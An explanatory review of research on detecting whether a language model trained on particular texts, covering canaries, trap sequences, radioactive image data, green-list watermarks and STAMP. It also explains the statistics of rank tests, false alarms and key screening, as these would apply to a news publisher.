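Meeus and colleagues tested whether passages planted in books could reveal that a model was trained on them, much as mapmakers used to add invented streets to recognise copies of their maps. The results were discouraging. They worked with the team training CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on three trillion tokens. They gave each of 7,500 public-domain books its own trap, a passage of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, which they inserted between one and 1,000 times.

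Traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.748 with the best attack. With 100 repetitions, the AUC was 0.639. For traps of 25 tokens, it stayed close to chance even with 1,000 repetitions. An AUC of 0.75 means that the average trap still ranks below about a quarter of the unused ones, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25, far above 0.01.

Part of the reason may be that all the copies were in one book. The model trained on stretches of 2,048 tokens, and an average book with 1,000 long traps fills only about 100 of these. The trap therefore appeared in perhaps 100 separate stretches, not 1,000, on each of the model's two passes through the book. The model was also small for the amount of data it trained on.

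Meeus and colleagues compared 500 traps in the training data with 500 similar ones they had left out. This comparison gives only an average over all the traps, so it does not bound the false positive rate for an individual author. Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment did not include a rank test, which could have bounded that rate for each trap.

An author could fix this by generating 10,000 candidate traps with the same method, publishing one chosen at random and keeping the other 9,999 for comparison. X is then the list of 10,000 candidates, and the bound applies. The strings can take any form, as long as the published one is chosen at random.

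This leaves room to choose strings that models memorise well. In the trap experiment, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the least surprising passages to 0.8 for the most surprising. But Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) warn in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* that low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of extra parameters, may be unable to learn text too far from ordinary language. In their study of this method, they had a language model write canaries with its word choice set to be more erratic than usual. These canaries left a stronger trace than the established designs, including random tokens.

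Other designs are meant to get past a provider's filters. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps that vary slightly from copy to copy, so that deduplication is less likely to remove them. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts, such as "Heritage Pie is from Argentina", with the country drawn at random from a list. An invented fact in readable text is more likely to break the second condition, because readers may believe it and repeat it. It would also be out of place in a newspaper. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports detection rates for five kinds of canary, but all 36,000 trials were simulations that involved no trained model.

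### Canaries in fine-tuning

In pretraining, every token of a document counts towards the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input, such as a customer's question, with the response the model should give. The model processes the input, but the provider usually masks it when computing the loss, so only the response counts.

In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to classify questions from bank customers. Some of the training examples were canaries with an invented customer name and a random four-digit code. The response always contained the code, but the input showed it in only one version of the experiment and had it blacked out in the other. After training, the researchers hid the code from the model and ranked the true code against all 10,000 possibilities.

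When the code was blacked out during training, the typical canary ranked first after 16 copies, which corresponds to a p-value of 1 in 10,000. When the code was visible in the input, the median exposure was still below 1.2 after 64 copies, which corresponds to a p-value above 0.4. For a model that reads screenshots, four copies were enough when the code was blacked out, but even 128 copies were almost undetectable when it was visible. This is probably because a model that can see the code only has to learn to copy it. When the researchers put a different code in the bank customer's question, the model copied that one every time.

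A provider that fine-tunes a model to summarise news would put the publisher's articles, including their canaries, in the masked input, where nothing in the loss rewards the model for predicting them. The study did not test this case directly, because every canary also appeared in the response, but the trace would presumably be even weaker. A canary that fails to stand out is therefore weak evidence that the provider did not use the articles.

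The study also found that the same number of copies can give very different results. In one small model, moving eight copies of each canary from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80, or from p = 0.10 to p = 0.009. Under some training schedules, the same move lowered exposure. The other canaries in the training data also affected the results. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 when all canaries had four copies, but typically ranked first when the data also included canaries with more copies. Because of this variation, nobody can promise a publisher that a given number of copies will be enough. The variation doesn't affect the false positive rate, which depends only on the random draw.

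### A different string for each outlet

A publisher may post an article on its own site, send it to subscribers and license it to a news portal, and a provider might have taken any of these copies. If they all carry the same canary, a positive result doesn't show which one the provider used. The publisher can draw a separate random string for each outlet and rank each one against its own alternatives. If only the portal's string ranks first, the training data contained the portal's version.

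This means running several tests, so each one needs a stricter threshold. With four outlets and an overall false positive rate of 1%, each string needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that many canaries can coexist in one training set. They built canaries from Unicode characters that are invisible on screen and placed up to 50 of them in separate groups of documents within a fine-tuning set of 5,000. To test a canary, they gave the model the first part and checked whether the output contained the rest, which requires only text access. Going from one canary to 50 did not lower the success rate, and for some models the rate rose. In a separate experiment, they ranked canaries against 99 unused ones and detected 29 out of 30, with no false alarms. However, they tested only fine-tuning, and a provider that knows about the method can remove invisible characters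 with a simple filter.

Splitting the archive between strings also leaves fewer copies of each. Because the portal has more pages, its string may rank first when the publisher's own does not, even if the provider trained on pages from both.

A string also identifies a version of the text, not the route by which it reached the provider. If a third site copies the article and its hidden string from the portal, a provider that crawls only the third site will still test positive for the portal's version. In a dispute, a provider with a licence from the portal could accept that result and answer that it had paid for that copy. A positive result for the string on the subscribers' pages would be much harder to explain.

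## Marking whole documents with a secret watermark

Filtering or copying can separate a canary from its article, but a watermark is a pattern in the words or pixels themselves. Researchers first showed with images that such a pattern can still be detectable in a model after training.

### Radioactive pictures

In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) marked pictures to find out later whether someone had trained an image classifier on them. A classifier sorts pictures into categories such as "bus" or "spaniel". It turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and compares this list with a list of weights for each category. ResNet-18, the network in their main experiments, has 512 features, so each list describes a direction in 512-dimensional space.

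The data owner picks a random direction for each category. The owner then alters the pixels of each picture, too slightly for anyone to see, so that the picture's features shift in its category's direction. During training, the classifier's weights for "bus" turn a little towards the bus direction, because this helps it recognise the marked pictures.

To test a suspect classifier, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between its weights and the direction. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the provider never used the marked pictures, the weights are independent of the owner's randomly chosen direction, so the cosine averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.04. As with a canary, the error rate follows from the owner's random choice and requires no retraining. A slight alignment in one category is weak evidence, so the test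 combines the p-values of all the categories.

Sablayrolles and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 categories. They reported a p-value below 10⁻⁴ when 1% of the training pictures carried the mark. A network trained from scratch develops its own features, so they first had to match these to the features of the network they had used for marking. The test also worked on three other types of network, although for one of them the p-value at 1% was higher, at about 0.007. When they had no access to the weights, they could compare the model's loss on marked and unmarked pictures, but this detected training on the marked pictures only when they made up about 20% of the data. They got better results by training a second network to imitate the probabilities that the suspect model gave to each category, then testing the second network's weights. This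 gave a p-value below 10⁻³ when 2% of the data was marked.

"Radioactive Data: Tracing Through Training" called the property radioactivity, after the tracers used in medicine, and described its method as a proof of concept. A provider that looked for the marks could probably find the direction used to make them.

Picture agencies worry more about image generators than about classifiers. Watermarks from latent diffusion models, a common type of generator, tend not to carry over to a model trained on the marked pictures, probably because training compresses the pictures and adds noise to them. *BitMark* (2025) reports a watermark that carries over when another generator is fine-tuned on the marked output. However, it marks pictures as a generator produces them, so it doesn't help an agency that sells photographs.

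### Green words and red words

A text has no pixels to adjust, so the owner has to change some of the words. The usual method adapts a scheme that researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023 for identifying chatbot output. For a news article it would run as follows:

1. The owner picks a secret key, which is a random number, and a window size, for example two tokens.
2. A language model rephrases the article one token at a time. Before each token, a formula combines the key with the two preceding tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, usually 25% or 50%.
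3. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red token by e^δ.
4. The owner publishes the rephrased article and keeps the key.

Suppose the model has written "at the council's next" and gives "meeting" a probability of 60% and "session" 30%. If "session" is green and everything else is red, a bonus of 2 raises its probability to 76%. After a different pair of tokens, "session" may be red and "meeting" green, so readers will not notice the model favouring one word. But the model makes hundreds of such choices in the article, and anyone with the key can count how many of the chosen tokens are green.

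The owner needs a rephrasing model that it can run with its own key. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will watermark their text, and other large providers are also introducing watermarks, to comply with the EU AI Act. Each company holds the key to its own watermark, so if the regional publisher had Claude rephrase its articles, it could not look for Anthropic's watermark in another company's model.

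Once the articles are public, the tester can check whether a suspect model has picked up the preference for green tokens. The tester collects the model's predictions, compares each with the green list for its window, and counts the green ones. If the provider didn't train on the marked articles, its model's predictions are independent of the lists, so each is as likely to be green as any token in the vocabulary. The count then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses, provided the tester leaves out repetitions that would count the same evidence twice.

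With 10,000 scored tokens and a green share of 0.25, an innocent model should produce about 2,500 green predictions. The suspect model produces 2,700:

z = (2,700 − 2,500) / √(10,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 200 / 43.3 ≈ 4.6

The p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number by chance, is about 2 in a million. The effect is small, with 27% of the scored tokens green instead of the expected 25%. With only 1,000 scored tokens, the same 27% would give a p-value of about 0.08, so a watermark test needs a lot of text.

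### Reading mode

The simplest way to collect predictions is to score text that the suspect model generates freely. This works badly because the split between green and red tokens is different for every window, and a model can learn the preference only for windows that occurred in its training data. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, like that of the first Llama models, gives about a billion possible two-token windows, and 14 million tokens of marked text can cover at most 1.4% of them. Freely generated text therefore includes many windows for which the model learned no preference, and these add noise to the count.

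*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced reading mode to solve this. The tester feeds the marked text to the model and records, at each position, the token the model rates most likely to come next. Suppose an article contains "will close the pool in March", and after "close the" the model's top prediction is "library". The tester records whether "library" is green for the window "close the". The model then makes its next prediction from the article's real word, "pool", instead of "library", so it goes through the marked windows one after another whatever it predicts.

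When 10% of the fine-tuning data was marked, scoring 250,000 tokens gave an average result of about 10⁻¹² in reading mode, but only 10⁻³ with generated text.

Reading mode requires open-weight or score access, although the tester needs only the top prediction at each position, not its probability. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) warn that reading mode becomes expensive if every token takes a separate call to a commercial interface. They still needed it at the low shares of marked text they studied, because generated text gave too weak a signal.

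### Fine-tuning on marked instructions

Sander and colleagues studied a problem that AI companies themselves face when a competitor trains a model on their chatbot's answers. They had Llama-2-chat, a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They produced one set with a watermark and one without, and mixed them into six datasets in which 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the text was marked. They then fine-tuned a copy of Llama-1-7B, an older model, on each dataset for three passes.

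With open weights, they detected the watermark at a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked. They didn't need any of the model's training text for this test. Instead, they generated new instructions with the same key, which shared enough two-token windows with the training data to reveal the watermark. When they used the exact training texts, marking 1% of the data was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The model fine-tuned on unmarked data gave unremarkable p-values.

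The regional publisher would be between these two cases, because it knows its own articles but not which of them the provider took. The researchers simulated this by mixing the training texts with other marked text, again with 5% of the fine-tuning data marked. The p-value was still below 10⁻³⁰ when one in ten of the test texts came from the training data, and the average was between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ when one in a hundred did. So the publisher could run the test on every article it had marked, even if the provider had used only some of them.

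Results were weaker with text-only access. If the tester didn't know the training texts, about 10% of the data had to be marked to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁵, and the test took roughly 10,000 queries. Knowing the texts helped a great deal, because the tester could ask the model the same questions it had trained on. Later work, such as *Leave No TRACE* (2025), focuses on text-only access.

The strength of the trace also depended on how the provider trained the model. With all the data marked and 10,000 scored tokens, the average p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass over the data and 10⁻³⁵ after four. Low-rank fine-tuning weakened the result from 10⁻³² to 10⁻¹¹. A provider might try to remove the mark by fine-tuning the model again on unmarked, human-written text. In an experiment with 10% marked data, this weakened the average from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which would still be strong evidence.

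Window size mattered even more. In a text-only test with 30,000 scored tokens and fully marked training data, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ with a two-token window and only 0.04 with a four-token window. Short windows recur more often in the training data, so the model has more chances to learn which tokens tend to follow them.

Sander and colleagues caution that the 5% threshold depends on the watermark and the training method. *TextSeal* (2026) later applied their open-weight test to newer models trained on another model's watermarked reasoning, and detection was again strong.

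Watermarked documents could plausibly make up 5% of the training data when a company fine-tunes a model on a few thousand documents, but not in pretraining, where other data dilutes them far more.

### Pretraining on marked exam questions

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), a second study by much the same team, came closer to these conditions. It looked at benchmarks, the sets of test questions that researchers use to compare models. If a provider trains a model on the questions, deliberately or because its crawler picked them up, the model's score no longer measures its ability.

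Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rephrased the questions of three benchmarks, using a separate key for each benchmark and a green list that covered 50% of the vocabulary. One original question was an unfinished sentence about what determines an object's acceleration besides its mass. With a strong watermark, it became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", and 73% of its tokens were green. Several Llama models scored about as well on the rephrased questions as on the originals.

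The researchers then trained models with one billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. They inserted the three benchmarks 0, 4, 8 or 16 times, at regular intervals during the middle half of training, and tested each model in reading mode. The table gives the p-values and, in brackets, the percentage-point gains in exam score.

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | Part of MMLU (325,000 tokens) |
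|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test is useful to benchmark creators because it detected training on the questions with high confidence whenever that training had raised the score by about ten points. It missed only the smallest benchmark when the training data contained four copies of it, which raised the score by about three points.

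The figures are harder to apply to a publisher. Four copies of ARC-Easy made up about 45 parts per million of the training data, while the publisher's archive would make up less than three parts per million of a training set like Llama 3's, and the provider may use each article only once. In a similar experiment by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, one pass over the marked text left no reliable trace. But the publisher has up to 40 million tokens to score, over 100 times as many as the largest of these benchmarks, and larger models memorise more. None of these experiments tested whether those advantages would compensate for the lack of repetition.

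This time the longer window worked better. With 16 copies of ARC-Easy, the p-value was about 10⁻³⁹ for a two-token window and 10⁻²⁶ for a one-token window. The earlier comparison fixed the number of scored tokens at 30,000, but here it depended on the window, because the test counts each combination of window and prediction only once. A small benchmark has few distinct one-token windows, so the test scored only 28,000 tokens with a one-token window, compared with 47,000 with a two-token window. A one-token window may therefore suit a large archive better than a small collection.

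The suspect model may also use a different vocabulary from the rephrasing model, in which case the tester can count only tokens that exist in both. A provider could escape the test by having another model rephrase the questions again. It could also mask the questions and train only on the answers, which leaves no trace of the questions' watermark, for the same reason that masked canaries are hard to detect.

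### Publishing one version and keeping the others

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses the same watermark but doesn't count green tokens. The owner has a language model rephrase each document several times, each time with a different watermark key. The owner then publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the rest private. Later, the tester checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones.

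The measure is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. For each document, the tester subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from that of the published one, then runs a t-test on the differences. Suppose that over 1,000 documents the published version is lower by 0.3 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3:

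t = −0.3 / (3 / √1,000) ≈ −3.2

The p-value is about 0.0008. Comparing versions of the same document matters because some articles are far easier to predict than others, and these differences would otherwise hide the small effect of training.

The private versions serve the same purpose as the canaries that the owner could have drawn but didn't. They are a better comparison than the unpublished drafts that Maini and colleagues had proposed for dataset inference, because the same model wrote all the versions in the same way. A simple classifier based on word counts could usually distinguish human originals from rephrasings, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing rephrasings made with different keys. Summaries of an article on other websites should make all its versions more predictable to about the same degree, but verbatim quotations would make the published version more predictable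 than the private ones.

Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens that included four watermarked benchmarks. Each benchmark appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the data. The watermark test gave p-values from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. On the same data, standard membership inference attacks were no better than guessing, and dataset inference detected at most two of the four benchmarks. When they repeated the test with ordinary rephrasings that had no watermark, the p-values were about 20 to 200 times larger. The watermark seems to help because it makes the rephrased versions differ more from one another and makes each one slightly more surprising, and so easier to memorise.

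In twelve checks on texts that the model had not trained on, the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.73. There were no false alarms, but twelve checks are too few to show that the error rate is low.

Two further tests used text more like a publisher's. The researchers trained the same model on 3.3 billion tokens, including 500 marked abstracts of research papers and 44 marked posts from a newsletter about AI. The p-value was 3 × 10⁻¹² for the abstracts and 0.002 for the newsletter, where they treated each paragraph as a separate document.

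These are the most encouraging results so far for a publisher whose articles a provider may use only once. But the researchers got them by further training an existing small model, and the trace weakened as they added more data, quickly at first and then very little between four and six billion tokens. A commercial training set can be thousands of times larger. The method also needs the probability of every token in the text, which is more than reading mode requires.

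### What rephrasing does to a text

To use either method, an owner has to publish wording that a machine chose. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge rephrased abstracts of their own papers. Of 40 rephrased abstracts, the researchers preferred four to the originals, accepted 24 as they were, and said 11 needed minor edits and one needed major edits. GPT-4 rated 99% of 1,000 rephrased abstracts as acceptable or better, compared with 70% for the researchers. If the same share of news articles needed edits as the researchers found for abstracts, the publisher would have to correct about 15,000 of its 50,000 articles by hand.

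The corrections can also invalidate the test. If an editor improves only the version that goes online, it differs from the private ones in more than its key, and the publisher is again comparing a polished article with drafts. The editor has to correct every version before the random draw.

Automatic similarity scores miss errors that a reader would catch. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model rephrase passages from *A Christmas Carol*. Dickens gives Scrooge a very low fire, "nothing on such a bitter night". In the watermarked version, its flames burn "with a fierce intensity", yet the passage scored 0.925 out of 1 for similarity. Elsewhere, Scrooge's "If I could work my will" became "If I could change my ways", which is close to the opposite of what he means. A change like that to a quotation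 in a news report would misquote the speaker.

A larger model makes fewer such mistakes, but its watermark is weaker. It usually assigns a higher probability to its top choice for the next word, so the bonus for green tokens has less effect. Sander and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model fixed some exam questions that the eight-billion-parameter model had garbled, but they had to raise the bonus from 2 to 8 to get the same share of green tokens.

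A strong bonus is risky wherever only one word is right, as in names, dates, prices and doses. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where a watermark has no real choice of word after "Principia". If the rephrasing model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9% and only the alternatives are green, a bonus of 2 raises the chance of a wrong word from 0.1% to 0.7%, and a bonus of 4 raises it to 5%.

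The problem is clear in computer code, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Fernandez and colleagues added a related watermark to short programs by having language models rephrase them, with the models set to vary their word choice. When a 70-billion-parameter model did the rephrasing, 90% of the programs still worked, but the watermark was detectable in practically none of them at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With an eight-billion-parameter model, only 71% worked, and the watermark was detectable in 29% of those. These figures are for detection in the programs themselves, and a model trained on them would presumably carry an even fainter trace.

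At the setting that gave the strongest marks, the similarity score between rephrased Wikipedia articles and the originals was 0.95 in English, 0.91 in French and 0.84 in Russian, although the score may be less reliable outside English. Long documents also tended to get shorter. When the model rephrased 4,000 tokens at once, it began to summarise, and the result was only 70% as long as the original. Rephrasing 500 tokens at a time raised this to 86%.

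Novelists and poets could hardly accept changes to their wording, since the wording is the work. Publishers of statutes, contracts, medical instructions or court transcripts could hardly accept them either, because changing a word may change the meaning. Exam questions and routine descriptive copy are better candidates, as long as someone checks the altered text.

The regional publisher could compromise by having the model rephrase only the text around quotations, names and figures. This would protect the facts most likely to cause trouble if changed, but it would leave fewer tokens to carry the watermark. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) propose small local edits that bring chosen pairs of words together, and report that these preserve meaning better than a full rephrasing.

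## False alarms and missed signals in watermark tests

The p-value of a watermark test usually comes from the binomial formula, which assumes that scored predictions are independent and that each is green with a known probability. If the predictions are not independent, or the assumed probability is slightly wrong, the test can flag a provider that never used the marked text.

If a watermark test assumes the wrong rate of matches in unmarked text, testing more text makes the result more misleading. One older method replaces words with chosen synonyms and then tests for an excess of them, assuming that each synonym has a fixed frequency in ordinary text. Sander and colleagues ran the inventors' code on text that had no watermark. The p-value was 0.76 for ten lines, but it fell to 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 500 lines and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000 lines, falsely indicating a watermark.

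### Repeated phrases

Suppose hundreds of the regional publisher's court reports end with "the case continues", and "continues" happens to be green after "the case". A model that predicts this ending 500 times adds 500 green predictions to the count, but they all come from one toss. In the earlier example, 2,700 of 10,000 predictions were green instead of the expected 2,500, an excess of 4.6 standard deviations. If each toss had been counted 25 times, there would be only 400 separate tosses, the standard deviation would be five times as large, and the p-value would rise from 2 in a million to about 0.18. The usual remedy is de-duplication, which means counting each combination of window and prediction only once.

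A watermark test can raise a false alarm when the tester feeds marked text to the model. Marked text is full of green tokens, and language models tend to repeat what they have just read. Sander and colleagues give the example of a passage that contains "The weather is nice" twice. At the second "weather is", almost any model will predict "nice" because it has just read the first sentence. If "nice" is green, the test counts this copying as evidence of training. With text-only access, the same thing happens when the tester asks a marked question and the answer repeats its wording.

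The researchers measured the effect on a model fine-tuned only on unmarked text, so its p-values should have averaged 0.5. They scored a million tokens and counted each combination once. The average p-value was 0.053 with open weights and below 10⁻³⁰ with text-only access. They then added a second rule, which skips any prediction whose window already occurs in the prompt or earlier in the passage. The averages rose to 0.46 and 0.42, respectively. The second rule makes the test less powerful because it discards some usable evidence, but the researchers accept this to get valid p-values.

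### Choosing among drafts

The way the owner marks the text can also cause a false alarm. Fernandez and colleagues tested WaterMax, which gives green tokens no bonus. Instead, the rephrasing model writes several ordinary drafts of each short stretch of text, and the software keeps the one with the most green tokens. They marked about 100,000 tokens of rephrased Dickens with WaterMax and ran the reading-mode test on a model that had never trained on that text. The p-value was 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.93 when they marked the passages by ordinary green-list sampling.

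For example, suppose the software is choosing between two drafts of a sentence: "the pool will close in March" and "the pool will shut next spring". If "in" is green after "will close", the first draft gains a point and the software is more likely to keep it. If "in" is red, the software is more likely to discard that draft, and then "will close" never reaches the published article. The tester later feeds the article to a model that wasn't trained on it. After "will close", the model predicts "in", as most models would. That prediction is green more often than expected by chance, because the software has discarded many of the cases in which it would have been red.

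Green-list sampling chooses each word without using the list for the next one. The list for "pool will" affects the choice of "close", and the list for "will close" affects only the word after that. A model that wasn't trained on the watermarked text is therefore no more likely to predict a green word after "will close" than anywhere else. Beam search is less clear because it keeps several candidate passages and chooses between them. It gave a p-value of 0.76 in the same experiment, but one unremarkable p-value is weak evidence that the method is safe from false alarms.

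### Keys that happen to suit a model

A secret key fixes the green lists permanently, and some keys happen to put common continuations on them, such as "the" after "one of". Any model of English predicts these continuations, whether or not it was trained on the watermarked text. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key with an expected green share of 50.5% instead of 50%. Over 10,000 scored tokens, this shift is one standard deviation and does little harm, but over a million it is ten, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

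Before their experiments, they tested 50 candidate keys for each combination of vocabulary and marking method on 100 short unmarked texts, and kept the key whose p-values were closest to those expected for unmarked text. One hundred texts are too few to reliably distinguish a bad key from an unlucky one. For green lists with the Llama 3 vocabulary, the average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.037, and chance alone would produce 0.029. But they then checked the chosen keys against 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

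Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same problem when testing models rather than texts. They had marked two sets of documents with two keys, and one key scored higher than the other even on models trained only on the unmarked originals. The difference appeared when they continued training an existing model, Qwen3-1.7B, but models trained from scratch showed little sign of it. This suggests that the key happened to match tendencies the existing model already had. They add that earlier studies may have picked keys that didn't have this problem without reporting it.

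### One key for a whole collection

STAMP, the method of Rastogi and colleagues, has a related weakness, although it doesn't count green tokens. Its t-test assumes that the published and private versions are, on average, equally predictable to a model that wasn't trained on the data. This is true when averaged over all possible keys, but the owner uses only a few, and the versions made with one key may be slightly more predictable throughout the collection.

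Huang and colleagues measured the false alarm rate on two models that had not trained on the marked text, using 1,000 random sets of keys for each. At a threshold of 0.05, the test gave false alarms in up to 15.8% of trials on exam questions from MMLU, more than three times the stated 5%. At that rate, a dozen independent checks like those of Rastogi and colleagues would still produce no false alarms about 13% of the time.

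Huang and colleagues also examined a step in the original method that caps the highest 5% of the differences to keep a few odd documents from dominating the result. With the cap, the average difference became negative in models that had not been trained on the data, which counts as evidence of training. The false positive rate exceeded the stated level for every model and dataset they tried. A likely explanation is that the highest differences come from documents whose published version is unusually hard to predict, so capping them removes evidence in the provider's favour.

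This does not overturn the detections that Rastogi and colleagues reported. They also ran the same test, with the same texts and keys, on the Pythia model before it trained on the marked benchmarks. The p-values were between 0.31 and 0.54 before training and below 0.001 afterwards, and neither the keys nor the cap can explain that change.

The regional publisher can't test a commercial model before and after training, but it could randomly choose which version of each article to publish, with a separate draw for each. A key that makes text more predictable would then appear in the published version of some articles and a private version of others, so its effect would tend to cancel out. Without the cap, the expected difference would be zero for a model that wasn't trained on the articles. The test may lose some power, since the published archive would no longer carry a single key throughout.

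### Ranking the true key against a million others

Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose replacing the binomial formula in tests that count green tokens. The tester scores the suspect model's predictions with the true key and with many random keys. The p-value is the true key's rank divided by the number of keys, and they used a million.

Suppose the regional publisher's key scores five standard deviations above the expected number of green predictions. The binomial formula gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. The tester then draws 999,999 other keys. If the formula were right, probably none of them would do as well. But suppose that scores vary between keys by half as much again as the formula assumes, and 429 of the other keys reach the publisher's score or beat it. The publisher's key ranks 430th:

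p = 430 / 1,000,000 = 0.00043

This is still good evidence, but it is about 1,500 times weaker than the formula suggested.

The extra computation is small because the model processes the text only once. The tester saves the model's predictions and checks them against each key's own green lists. A key that ranks first has a p-value of one in a million. To report a smaller p-value, the tester needs more keys or, as with canaries, a fitted bell curve.

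This is the canary rank test with keys in place of strings, so the same bound applies. If a model was not trained on the watermarked data, a randomly drawn key ranks k-th or better with probability at most k in a million. Huang and colleagues use the same argument to bound the error rate of their word-pair watermark.

Unlike in a canary test, the tester scores all the keys on the same text, which the publisher marked with only one of them. Anything that links the text to its key without training will therefore raise only the true key's score. Copying from earlier in a passage does this, and so does WaterMax's choice among drafts. The tester still has to remove duplicates, and a WaterMax key would still rank far too high in a model that wasn't trained on the text.

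Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked the ranking on models that had trained on unmarked text. Pooled over many keys, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. But the false-positive rate is guaranteed only on average over possible keys, and a publisher has only one. If that key is among the 1% that give the lowest p-values for a particular family of models, the test may flag every model in that family at a threshold of 0.01, even those that never trained on the marked text. A second positive result with the same key and the same articles therefore does not independently confirm the first.

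### Screening keys

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners may need to look for "quiet" keys, which show no unusual scores on models that have not seen the marked text. The publisher could test candidate keys on an open model released before its first marked article. But a key selected this way would not be an ordinary random draw, so comparing it with a million random keys would not be fair.

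Suppose that an owner, by mistake or on purpose, picks a key from the highest-scoring tenth, and that the suspect model has the same tendencies as the model used for screening. This key will always rank in the top tenth among unscreened keys, so a model that was not trained on the owner's data will produce a p-value of 0.01 or less in 10% of cases instead of 1%. An owner who picks from the lowest-scoring tenth risks a missed signal instead, because training on the watermarked data has to raise the key's score from near the bottom of the ranking to above almost all the others before the test detects anything.

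Both errors disappear if all the comparison keys have passed the same screen as the owner's key, because the owner's key is then once again a random draw from the same group. This requires fixing the pass mark in advance and then drawing the owner's key at random from the keys that pass. If the owner instead kept the best of 50 candidates, as Fernandez and colleagues did for their experiments, comparing it with ordinary passing keys would not work, because the best of 50 is not a typical passing key. If half of all keys pass, the tester has to screen about two million to get a million, which is practical because the screening model also needs to read the text only once.

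### How much marked text leaves a trace

Using a sounder p-value, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how often the test detects training. They used 1,500 documents about invented people and events, so the model could not have learned about them from other training data. A language model rephrased the documents to add the watermark, with a strong bonus of 4, a two-token window and a green share of 50%. The suspect model was always Qwen3-1.7B or a new model of the same design.

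In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained each model on 131 million tokens. They divided the documents into 2, 4, 8 or 16 groups, gave each group its own key, and varied the number of passes from one to 16. Text marked with each key made up between 0.05% and 6.3% of the training data. After eight passes, the test almost perfectly separated models trained on a group from models that were not, whatever the group's size. After a single pass over the smaller groups, the AUC was between 0.56 and 0.60, not much better than guessing.

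Repetition mattered far more than the total amount of marked text. In the four settings below, the model processed about 1.1 million marked tokens per key, or roughly 0.8% of its training data.

| Documents per key (approximate) | Passes | Typical p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 375 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 190 | 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 95 | 16 | 10⁻²¹ |

This is bad news for a publisher with a large archive that a provider may use only once.

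The second set of experiments came closer to pretraining, with about 10 billion tokens per run. Marked text made up 0.005% of the data when the model saw it once and about 0.077% when it saw it 16 times. Half the runs continued training the existing Qwen model, and half started from scratch. For repeated passes, the researchers either mixed the marked documents in evenly or inserted them all in periodic bursts. The table gives typical p-values, the smallest of which are extrapolated from a bell curve.

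| Passes | Marked share | Existing model (even / bursts) | From scratch (even / bursts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.038% | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.0001 / 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.077% | 0.007 / 0.0002 | 10⁻⁴⁸ / 10⁻³¹ |

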